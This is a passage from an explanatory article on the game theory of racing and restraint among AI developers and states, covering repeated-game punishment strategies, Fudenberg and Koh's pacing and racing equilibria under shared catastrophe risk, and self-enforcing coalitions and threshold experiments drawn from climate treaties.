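The discount factor now matters only to the extent that the rival will still be able to retaliate. With these payoffs, even a player with a discount factor close to 1 would break the deal if q were above one half, because it cares as much about winning a permanent prize as about losing future cooperation.

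The chance of winning outright, q, probably isn't constant. It may be close to zero while AI systems are weak and rise as they approach the point where they can speed up their own development. If both sides know that q will pass the critical value in turn ten, both expect a race then, and restraint can unravel backward from that turn just as it does from a known last turn. The fact that a deal has held for years is therefore only weak evidence that it will hold when the stakes are highest.

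Nobody knows how large q is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of the race might not gain a decisive strategic advantage at all, which would make retaliation a much stronger deterrent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories that race without threatening one another, and finds that the share of computing power they use for research depends heavily on how decisive a lead is. In its baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and each laboratory uses half its computing power for research. That share falls to 8 per cent if a lead is half as decisive and rises to 95 per cent if it is twice as decisive. The baseline share is an assumption, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

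A long future can even make conflict more likely. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed this in a model where fighting affects who controls resources later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a related case in which two players repeatedly divide a resource and one is about to become stronger. Rejecting an offer triggers a costly lottery for the whole resource.

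In another invented example, Arbor and Beacon share a market worth 1 per turn. Arbor can force a showdown that costs each company 0.5 and gives the winner the whole market permanently. Arbor has a 50% chance of winning if it acts now, but only a 10% chance from next turn on.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbor forces a showdown now** | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Arbor waits and receives the whole market this turn** | 1 | 1.45 |

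The second row shows the best offer Beacon can credibly make, because once Beacon is stronger, it will give Arbor no more than Arbor could get by fighting. Arbor accepts this offer if it is impatient and fights if it is patient. In Tingley's experiment, raising the chance of another round made costly breakdowns more common, especially among experienced players. A state that expects a rival to overtake it in AI could be in Arbor's position, and caring about the long term would then give it a reason to act before the balance shifts.

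### Forgiving strategies

Grim trigger makes the heaviest threat available, but a single breach or false alarm ends cooperation for good. Both sides would then be tempted to renegotiate and start again, which weakens the threat. A shorter punishment can also deter cheating. If the players answer a breach with k turns of racing and then return to the deal, cheating doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

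With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, one turn of punishment is never enough to deter defection. Two turns are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players also uses punishments of limited length. Punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff, so the punisher must have a reason to go through with it, such as the prospect of further punishment if it doesn't.

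Forgiveness is most useful when players make mistakes. Suppose honest conduct has a 5 per cent chance each turn of looking like a breach. Under grim trigger, the companies would cooperate for about 20 turns on average and then race for ever. With a two-turn punishment, they would race in about two of every 22 turns and get an average payoff of 2.8 per turn, close to the 3 they would get without false alarms.

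Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. It forgives a rival that returns to cooperation, but two players who both use it can get stuck after a mistake, taking turns to punish each other. It was still the most common choice in one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette cite, where players chose strategies for a game with a strong temptation to defect and a 90 per cent chance of another round. Tit-for-tat accounted for 39 per cent of their choices, grim trigger for 17 per cent and constant defection for 14 per cent.

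Forgiveness is riskier in a race because a developer that cheats keeps its lead after the punishment ends. That is why copying gave safe developers no protection in Han and colleagues' short race. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes a newer race model in which copying can spread, depending on the maximum risk from unsafe development. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the most common strategy is to be unsafe in every round. At 60 per cent it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to start safe and then copy. So starting safe and then copying becomes the most common strategy only when developers already have strong reasons to fear unsafe development.

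### Punishing and rewarding rivals

A developer can try to take away a cheating rival's head start instead of racing in return. Han and colleagues add this option to the short race in their 2020 model of incentives. A punisher always develops safely, but after a rival's unsafe move it slows that rival down, which also slows itself. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it.

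Unsafe developers are again 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, so without punishment the dilemma zone runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent chance of disaster. The table, calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas, shows how the zone narrows when punishment slows both parties equally.

| Speed that each party loses | Chance of disaster above which punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers |
|---|---|
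| 0 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

A slowed unsafe developer may still win, but it takes longer, so the prize is worth less per round. At a loss of 1.5, neither party can finish the race, so there is no prize to gain by cheating. Punishment can therefore work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. But once unsafe developers have disappeared, developers who never punish do just as well as punishers and can replace them, and unsafe development can then return.

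Punishment can also slow progress for no gain. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from its rival, it moves at 0.7 while the rival moves at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Safe development can then take over even when the danger is slight. At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two unsafe developers average about 69 points per round and two safe ones average 51, so punishment lowers the developers' payoff by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, though they again leave out harm to the public.

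Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarder gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards never suppressed unsafe development in the low-risk cases where it benefited everyone. At intermediate risk, they usually worked less well than punishment, and did better only when they were large and the recipient gained much more speed than the giver lost. Rewarders help safe development spread but stay rare, because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any always do better. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the danger is unknown and strong punishment when it is clearly high.

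A regulator may not know how dangerous a technology is until it is in use. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers who break a voluntary safety pledge. Developers who refuse the pledge can be unsafe without penalty, but those who pledge develop safely only with partners who have also pledged, so refusers can't exploit them. In simulations, open refusal spread when the danger was low, and safe development prevailed when it was high. At intermediate danger, developers who kept the pledge and punished those who broke it did best. However, when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers made the pledge and cheated.

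## When rivals who share the risk of disaster slow down unprompted

Punishments, rewards and pledges restrain a developer by changing how others treat it after it races. A developer may also hold back because it fears the technology. If a disaster would ruin every company in the industry, the leading company has a reason to slow down even when nobody threatens it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when that reason is strong enough to make it slow down. The paper appeared in September 2026, two months after more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow the field down.

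### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so two years at full speed plus two at half speed equal three years at full speed. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

Meanwhile a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which may rise with the frontier's distance above the threshold. The danger comes from the most advanced system in existence, so a pause doesn't end it until the threshold has caught up. A disaster wipes out both firms' future profits, whichever firm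 caused it.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to go slowly.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

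- Level firms race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays it best, given that the other is catching up.

Both strategies depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold, not on their past actions. An equilibrium in such strategies is called a Markov perfect equilibrium. Restraint in this kind of equilibrium does not depend on retaliation for past actions or on threats that a firm would rather not carry out.

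### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose the firms start level with each other and on the threshold. Per unit of current profit, the value to each firm is P(0) if both pace for ever and R(0) if both race for ever, where 0 is their starting distance above the threshold.

If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk, so

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the firms may lose everything at any moment. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as a higher discount rate:

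R(0) = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

If the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give the same R(0).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, P(0) is 1/2.5, or 0.4, and R(0) is 1/(2 + λ). Only the ratios between the rates matter. If the firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year, one unit of time in this example is 30 years, and a hazard of 0.9 is about 3 per cent a year.

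The same reasoning gives the payoffs if one firm always raced and the other always paced. The firm that paces does badly because its rival's systems still expose it to the hazard.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races | Game if each firm chose once and for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (1% a year) | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
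| 0.9 (3% a year) | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 (4% a year) | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

As the technology becomes more dangerous, the same two firms move from deadlock through a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

### The three regimes

The game changes at two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. The upper one, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth one firm gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival's speed stays the same. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

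| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer the race. A firm that always races is guaranteed at least R(0) whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only increases its profit. Neither firm would therefore stay in an arrangement that gave it 0.4 when it could get 0.435 by racing.

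At 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium because a firm that falls behind at all goes to full speed, since it gains by catching up. A firm that speeds up first therefore faces the danger of a race without getting a lead. If its rival kept pacing regardless, racing would give it 0.417 instead of 0.4. Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium, and it leaves each with 0.345. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, so the outcome depends on what each firm believes about its rival.

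At 1.2, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing everywhere is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did.

### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the middle regime, the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. The hazard rises with distance, but the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold while the rival keeps racing, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or six years if the firms discount at 10 per cent.

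If the rival then paces as well, both are safe from that point on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets six safe years but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small difference is enough to make the leader race if it expects the rival never to slow down.

The upper cutoff comes from comparing R(0) with what a leader too far ahead to catch would get by pacing alone, which is 1/(r + β − gα), or one third. Pacing for a shorter time gives the leader a mixture of one third and R(0), so a brief slowdown benefits the leader only if R(0) is below one third. The slowdown fails at a hazard of 0.9, where R(0) is 0.345, but succeeds at 1.2, where R(0) is 0.313.

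If a firm that is level with a determined racer slows down, the racer takes over the frontier and the hazard stays the same. At 1.2, the slower firm gets 0.238 if the racer never relents, less than the 0.313 it would get by racing. Slowing down helps it only if the rival, once in front, starts to fear the danger and slows down too. Restraint without threats therefore depends on whichever firm is ahead.

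In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals become more cautious too. This can leave every firm better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime, a firm can expect its rival to respond this way only if the rival follows the pacing strategy.

### What a firm in the lead does

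A leader is less willing to wait when its rival is far behind, because it would have to grow slowly for a long time while the rival's rapid progress reduced the leader's profits. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold paces as long as its profits are less than about 2.4 times its rival's, and races for ever if they are higher. At a hazard of 0.6, a 14 per cent advantage in profits is enough to make it race. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead.

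The faster the follower moves, therefore, the more willing the leader is to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead made the leader reckless because it would lose the whole prize if a rival overtook it, whereas here a leader keeps earning after a rival draws level.

When the hazard rises with distance, a leader slightly above the threshold may race a little further before pausing, accepting some extra danger for higher profits while it waits.

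How far the firms have already gone matters even more. With the same 10 per cent discounting and a constant hazard of 0.9, level firms above the threshold pause if safety will catch up within about 3.7 years, and otherwise race for ever. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 5.5 years. A longer pause would sacrifice too much growth, and the danger would continue for most of that time. So even in the pacing-only regime, firms that start far enough above the threshold never pause. If today's AI systems are already well beyond what safety research can handle, their developers' shared fear of disaster may not be enough to make them stop.

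### Faster safety work, safer technology and patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, where a race was previously certain.

Even very fast safety work doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance and g is close to 1, racing firms move above the threshold only slowly. The danger of racing then shrinks along with the profit from it, so mutual racing can remain an equilibrium.

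Making the technology less deadly above the threshold has the opposite effect from raising the threshold. Suppose engineers cut the hazard from 1.2 to 0.3 (from 4 to 1 per cent a year). Firms that had been pacing in complete safety will now race, and face a 26 per cent chance of disaster over 30 years. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in races between states.

A patient firm has more reason to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come late and the firm gives them more weight. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff.

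### Equilibria that depend on past conduct

Firms can also use strategies that depend on past play, such as grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing can be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when, at every point along the path, each firm values joint pacing at least as much as a permanent race from then on. The result covers many profit functions besides the one in the example, but it requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α.

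Grim trigger sustains pacing when this condition holds. When it fails, no punishment by the rival can keep a firm pacing, because any firm can secure its racing payoff by racing. The condition fails at a hazard of 0.3, so the two firms cannot make permanent pacing stable by threatening each other and would need an outsider to change their payoffs.

Partial restraint is harder to rule out. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ is more than (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, r + λ is 3.3 and the right-hand side is 5, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the firms might sometimes slow down.

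Cooperation between the firms can also be dangerous for everyone else. If r + λ is below α and the hazard is constant and in the middle regime, patient firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to race while the other waits. Both then earn more than they would from a permanent race with no risk, but they keep exposing the world to disaster. A regulator therefore could not conclude that an agreement was safe just because both companies were honouring it.

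Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date that holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The limit applies when r is above α, g is above one half and the firms start level on the threshold. It holds because a firm can pause and let its rival take the lead. Disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has reason to protect itself, which also protects the firm that paused. This guarantees each firm a minimum payoff. Applying the argument repeatedly raises the minimum, because each firm can count on the other's guarantee later on. An equilibrium with too much danger would leave too little expected profit to pay both firms their minimum.

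In practice the limit may be loose. It is lower than the risk of an outright race only if pausing guarantees a firm a higher payoff than racing does. With the example's α, β and r, and g raised to 0.9, that requires a hazard above about 14, while the upper cutoff is 0.2. With 10 per cent discounting, a hazard of 14 means a 37 per cent chance of disaster every year. The result shows that extreme danger restrains firms in every equilibrium, but it offers little reassurance about moderate danger.

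All these results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see a new model only after a delay.

### More rivals and a final prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* drops the assumptions that there are only two firms and no final prize, although its laboratories cannot respond to one another over time. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and a new rival makes that share smaller. A new rival also brings more customers to compete for. In the paper's illustrative settings, going from two laboratories to three raises the share of computing power they use for research from 11 to 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent.

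If three laboratories followed a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. If only one of them adopted the rule's research share, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance would fall to 57 per cent. One laboratory's restraint would thus achieve about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

The prize matters because it rewards a head start, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms only earn a stream of profits. Without it, the three laboratories would face a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent. This comparison depends on the model's assumed baseline and on how dangerous the race is. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

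Tan reaches the opposite conclusion to Fudenberg and Koh. In a race to deploy AGI first, a catastrophe would hurt both players whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out when a player compares moving now with letting the rival move. Making the catastrophe more severe then widens the range of conditions under which the players deploy a technology that does more harm than good. Shared danger restrains a firm only if waiting might lead its rival to wait too, and the rival has little reason to wait in a winner-takes-all race.

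Real competition may lie somewhere between these models. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. But company heads may want to be first for reasons other than profit. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won, and do not trust the others with very powerful AI. Such a belief gives them a reason to race even if the market offers no prize for being first.

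### Unknown risks and unknown rivals

Distrust also makes it harder to reach the pacing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't restart once they stop. Each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and thinks the rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will very probably do so.

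In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms can't predict when disaster will happen, but they know exactly where the safety threshold is. Work on climate treaties suggests that this knowledge is crucial. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) found that countries can easily coordinate to stay below a known threshold if avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, but that coordination typically fails when they don't know where the threshold is. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference.

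AI developers haven't agreed on a threshold, and they disagree about the danger beyond it. In the worked example, a firm that estimates the hazard at 0.9 prefers to pace, while one that estimates it at 0.3 prefers to race. Pacing fails even if the higher estimate is right, because the firm with the lower estimate acts on that estimate.

Whether firms slow down also depends on how steeply the hazard rises. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it rises less and less steeply as the frontier moves away from the threshold. Once the frontier is far from the threshold, going further adds little danger, which is one reason firms keep racing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* makes the opposite assumption about the last stretch before AI surpasses top human experts. In its full-speed scenario, the hazard climbs over 18 months from 0.5 per cent a month to a rate that would bring a 70 per cent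 chance of disaster within a month. If danger rises that steeply, firms might sensibly race at first and stop later, even if they start well above the threshold.

### Safety that firms pay for, and losses they don't

In the model, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do, but in reality developers do much of the safety research themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety knowledge as something a laboratory produces with computing power. In its main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent.

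If firms could raise g this way, pacing would become easier to sustain. But a higher threshold protects both firms, so each would be tempted to let the other raise it. Firms may also cancel part of the gain by going faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power leads racing laboratories to increase their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

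Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count a disaster only as lost profit, and note that any concern for the wider harm would make pacing easier. In the example, the firms prefer to race at a hazard of 0.3, but they would prefer pacing if each also counted a loss equal to about eight years of its profits at the time of the disaster. Liability law could impose such a loss only if a firm and its insurers survived to pay.

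When profits are growing fast, only a high risk of disaster will restrain firms that care only about profit. Suppose a firm doubles its profit every year by racing, its rival's racing reduces its growth by half as much as its own racing adds, and g is 0.5. The cutoffs are then equivalent to a 16 and a 29 per cent chance of disaster per year. Below 16 per cent, both firms would rather race. The model assumes that this growth lasts for ever, which it can't, so these figures overstate the temptation to race. They still show how a company could find racing profitable even if it believed its product had a one in ten chance of destroying the industry each year.

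## Coalitions and holdouts when there are more than two players

Most of these results concern two players, but a real agreement to slow down would need several companies in at least two countries. Suppose six AI developers each decide every turn whether to hold back. A developer that holds back loses ground worth 10 points, but it also makes disaster less likely, which is worth 4 points to each of the six. If all six hold back, each gets 24 − 10, or 14 points. A developer that races while the other five hold back gets 20. Whatever the others do, a developer gains 6 points by racing, because it keeps the 10 points and gives up only its own 4-point share of the benefit.

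Grim trigger could in principle prevent this. With a temptation of 20, a reward of 14 and a punishment of 0, a discount factor of 0.3 is enough. But a permanent race would also hurt the loyal developers. After one developer defects, the other five get 10 each if they carry on without it and 0 if they race. They would rather tolerate the defection, and a developer that expects this has no reason to comply.

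Cheats are also harder to identify with more players. In a two-player deal, a developer that has kept its word knows who broke it, but in a six-player deal it has five suspects. False alarms are also more frequent. If each honest developer has a 5 per cent chance per turn of looking like a cheat, there is a false alarm in about one turn in ten with two developers and one in four with six. Han and colleagues extend their copying strategy to groups, where a developer using it develops unsafely against everyone as soon as anyone else develops unsafely.

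### Coalitions that enforce themselves

Some players may hold back together even if others won't. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how large such a group can be when no court can enforce its agreement. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), economists had used these tests since 1983 to study price-fixing cartels.

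The tests assume that when a member leaves, the remaining members do whatever is best for them as a group. The table applies this to the six developers.

| Developers in the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 20 |

Only a coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would each lose 2 by holding back, so they would race too, and the one that left would get nothing. An outsider that joined would get 6 instead of 12. In a coalition of four, a member can leave knowing that the other three will keep holding back. The threat to stop holding back if a member leaves is therefore credible only when the coalition is just large enough to benefit its members.

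The three members gain 2 each while the three outsiders gain 12 each, so every developer would rather be an outsider. The theory doesn't determine which three become members. The six together gain 42, half of what they would gain if all held back.

Raising the benefit of restraint makes the stable coalition smaller, because fewer members are then enough to make it worthwhile.

| Benefit to each developer when one holds back | Size of the stable coalition | Each member gets | Each would get if all six held back |
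|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 26 |

In Barrett's own model, countries choose how much pollution to cut. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a version with ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. If three sign, they cut 120 units each and get 4,600 each, while the other seven still cut 40 each and get 6,200 each. If all ten signed, each would get 20,000. When a signatory leaves, the remaining members cut less, which automatically punishes it, but this punishment is too mild to hold more than three countries together, however many countries are in the model. The stable three-country treaty delivers about 12 per cent of the gain possible if all ten signed.

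Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable coalition can be any size, from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, large coalitions form only if cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty changes behaviour. Barrett also modelled a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate after a breach, and again found that treaties achieve little when many countries are involved.

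### What makes a coalition larger

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only if enough players join. If the six developers agree that nobody has to hold back until all six have signed, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 14, so each of them signs. The clause is less effective at keeping them in the agreement. If one developer later leaves, the other five can get 10 each by waiving the clause and 0 by enforcing it, so the clause deters leaving only to the extent that they are willing to let the whole deal collapse.

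Penalties on outsiders change the choice directly. Staying out saves a developer 6, so any penalty above 6 makes it join. Suppose instead that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each refusal makes an outsider lose 2.5. An outsider facing two members loses 5 and stays out, but one facing three would lose 7.5, so it joins. Each new member increases the loss for those still outside, so the coalition grows until it includes everyone. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade with non-members.

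A trade ban also hurts the members who impose it. If each member loses 1 for every outsider banned, the first three members lose 3 each, more than the 2 they gain from their coalition. They will impose the ban only if they expect the others to give in. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases and sectors.

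Players can also pay holdouts to join. A fourth developer that joins the coalition of three loses 6, and each of the other five gains 4. If those five each paid the new member 1.2, it would lose nothing and they would each be 2.8 better off. But each of the five would prefer the other four to pay. The payments must also be ongoing, because a developer paid in advance could take the money and leave.

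Proposals for AI treaties use both methods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which states earn a safety certificate only if they restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. It also describes plans for a joint research laboratory and for sharing AI resources with states that are not at the frontier. Shared resources are most attractive to states that have little frontier development to restrain. Those states could still matter later, for example by refusing to host data centres for a company trying to escape the rules.

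### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Barrett argues in his work on climate treaties that when a large group knows where a danger begins, the danger itself is enough to make members keep an agreement to avoid it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed gave each player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, knowing that neither was binding. They then all contributed once, at the same time.

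Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For others, after everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

| What the group knew | Average pledge per player | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threshold and loss | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
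| Loss only | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was unknown, players pledged slightly more but contributed about half as much, because they had more to gain by withholding. If a group would otherwise contribute exactly 150 chips towards a known threshold of 150, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15.05. If a group would otherwise contribute 200 chips towards a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, withholding one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The player then saves €1 and loses about €0.20 on average, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

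By the same calculation, a player should keep contributing only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by comparing five ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Possible threshold | Result | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
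|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | No group avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the rest had none | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the calculation predicts. Research that narrows this range may therefore have no effect on cooperation until the range is narrow enough. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

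The critical range depends on how bad the catastrophe is. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, it would be about 158 chips, and the group should cooperate even if it knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Developers who believed they would lose far more from a disaster than from restraint could therefore cooperate despite an uncertain threshold. But the students, unlike AI developers, all saw the same range of possible thresholds and the same loss. They also contributed only once, so nobody could respond to a low contribution.

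### AI models with many players

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies a similar threshold game to ethical norms in AI research. A population of 100 researchers divides into groups of up to 20. A researcher who follows the norm gives up a fraction c of their resources. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction m with probability r. Over time, researchers copy those who are doing better.

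Within any group, members who ignore the norm do better by c than those who follow it. A member is better off following it only when one more follower would bring the group up to the threshold, which happens less often in larger groups. The table is calculated from LaCroix and Mohseni's payoffs, assuming that half the population follows the norm, half of a group is enough for success, and each member of a group that fails loses half their resources on average.

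| Group size | Chance that one researcher's choice decides the outcome | Highest cost at which following the norm pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% of resources |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that norms spread best from small voluntary groups, when following them requires little sacrifice and people think failure would be serious. They also advise against putting many demands in one document, since a researcher who rejects one demand may reject the whole document.

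The advice about small groups assumes that only the group that fails suffers. This may be reasonable for a norm about how a laboratory treats its users, but a catastrophe from advanced AI would also hit the groups that had followed the norm. Dividing the world into small groups would therefore not make anyone's restraint more decisive. The model also assumes that everyone who claims to follow the norm does.

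In the short race of Han and colleagues, where one unsafe team is enough to take the whole prize, safe development spreads among N teams only if the chance of disaster from unsafe development exceeds

1 − 1/(s × N × H),

where s is the speed of unsafe development and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With s = 1.5, this threshold rises from 78 per cent for two teams to 88 per cent for three, 94 per cent for five and 98 per cent for ten. The lower end of the dilemma zone stays at 33 per cent however many teams there are, so every added team widens the zone.

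In a long race, extra teams also make safety less profitable. If the market is worth 4 per round and safety costs each team 1, two teams do better if both are safe once the chance of disaster exceeds 50 per cent. For three teams, the threshold is 75 per cent. With four or more, each safe team's share of the market no longer exceeds the cost of safety. These results assume that the market doesn't grow and that each team pays for its own safety work, so sharing that work would make safe development more affordable.

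### When a few leaders are enough

All the players in these models are equal, but a handful of companies and two countries lead AI development. Suppose there are two leading developers and four followers, and every player gains 8 for each leader that holds back and 2 for each follower that does. A player that holds back still loses 10, and all six would still get 14 each if they all held back. A coalition of the two leaders is now stable, because each leader gets 6 if both stay and nothing if either leaves. Each follower gets 16. The six together get 76 of a possible 84, compared with 42 when they were equal.

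There is a case for starting a coalition with the leading developers and states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats the United States and China as essential members of any agreement. It also notes that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and has a disputed political status, poses a difficulty. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that when some developers are much better connected than others, regulators may be able to influence the whole field by acting on a well-chosen few.

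A coalition of leaders loses its value as the followers catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. That requires about 81 per cent of the follower's progress to come at first from ideas that spread from the leader, which run out as the gap closes. The follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed.

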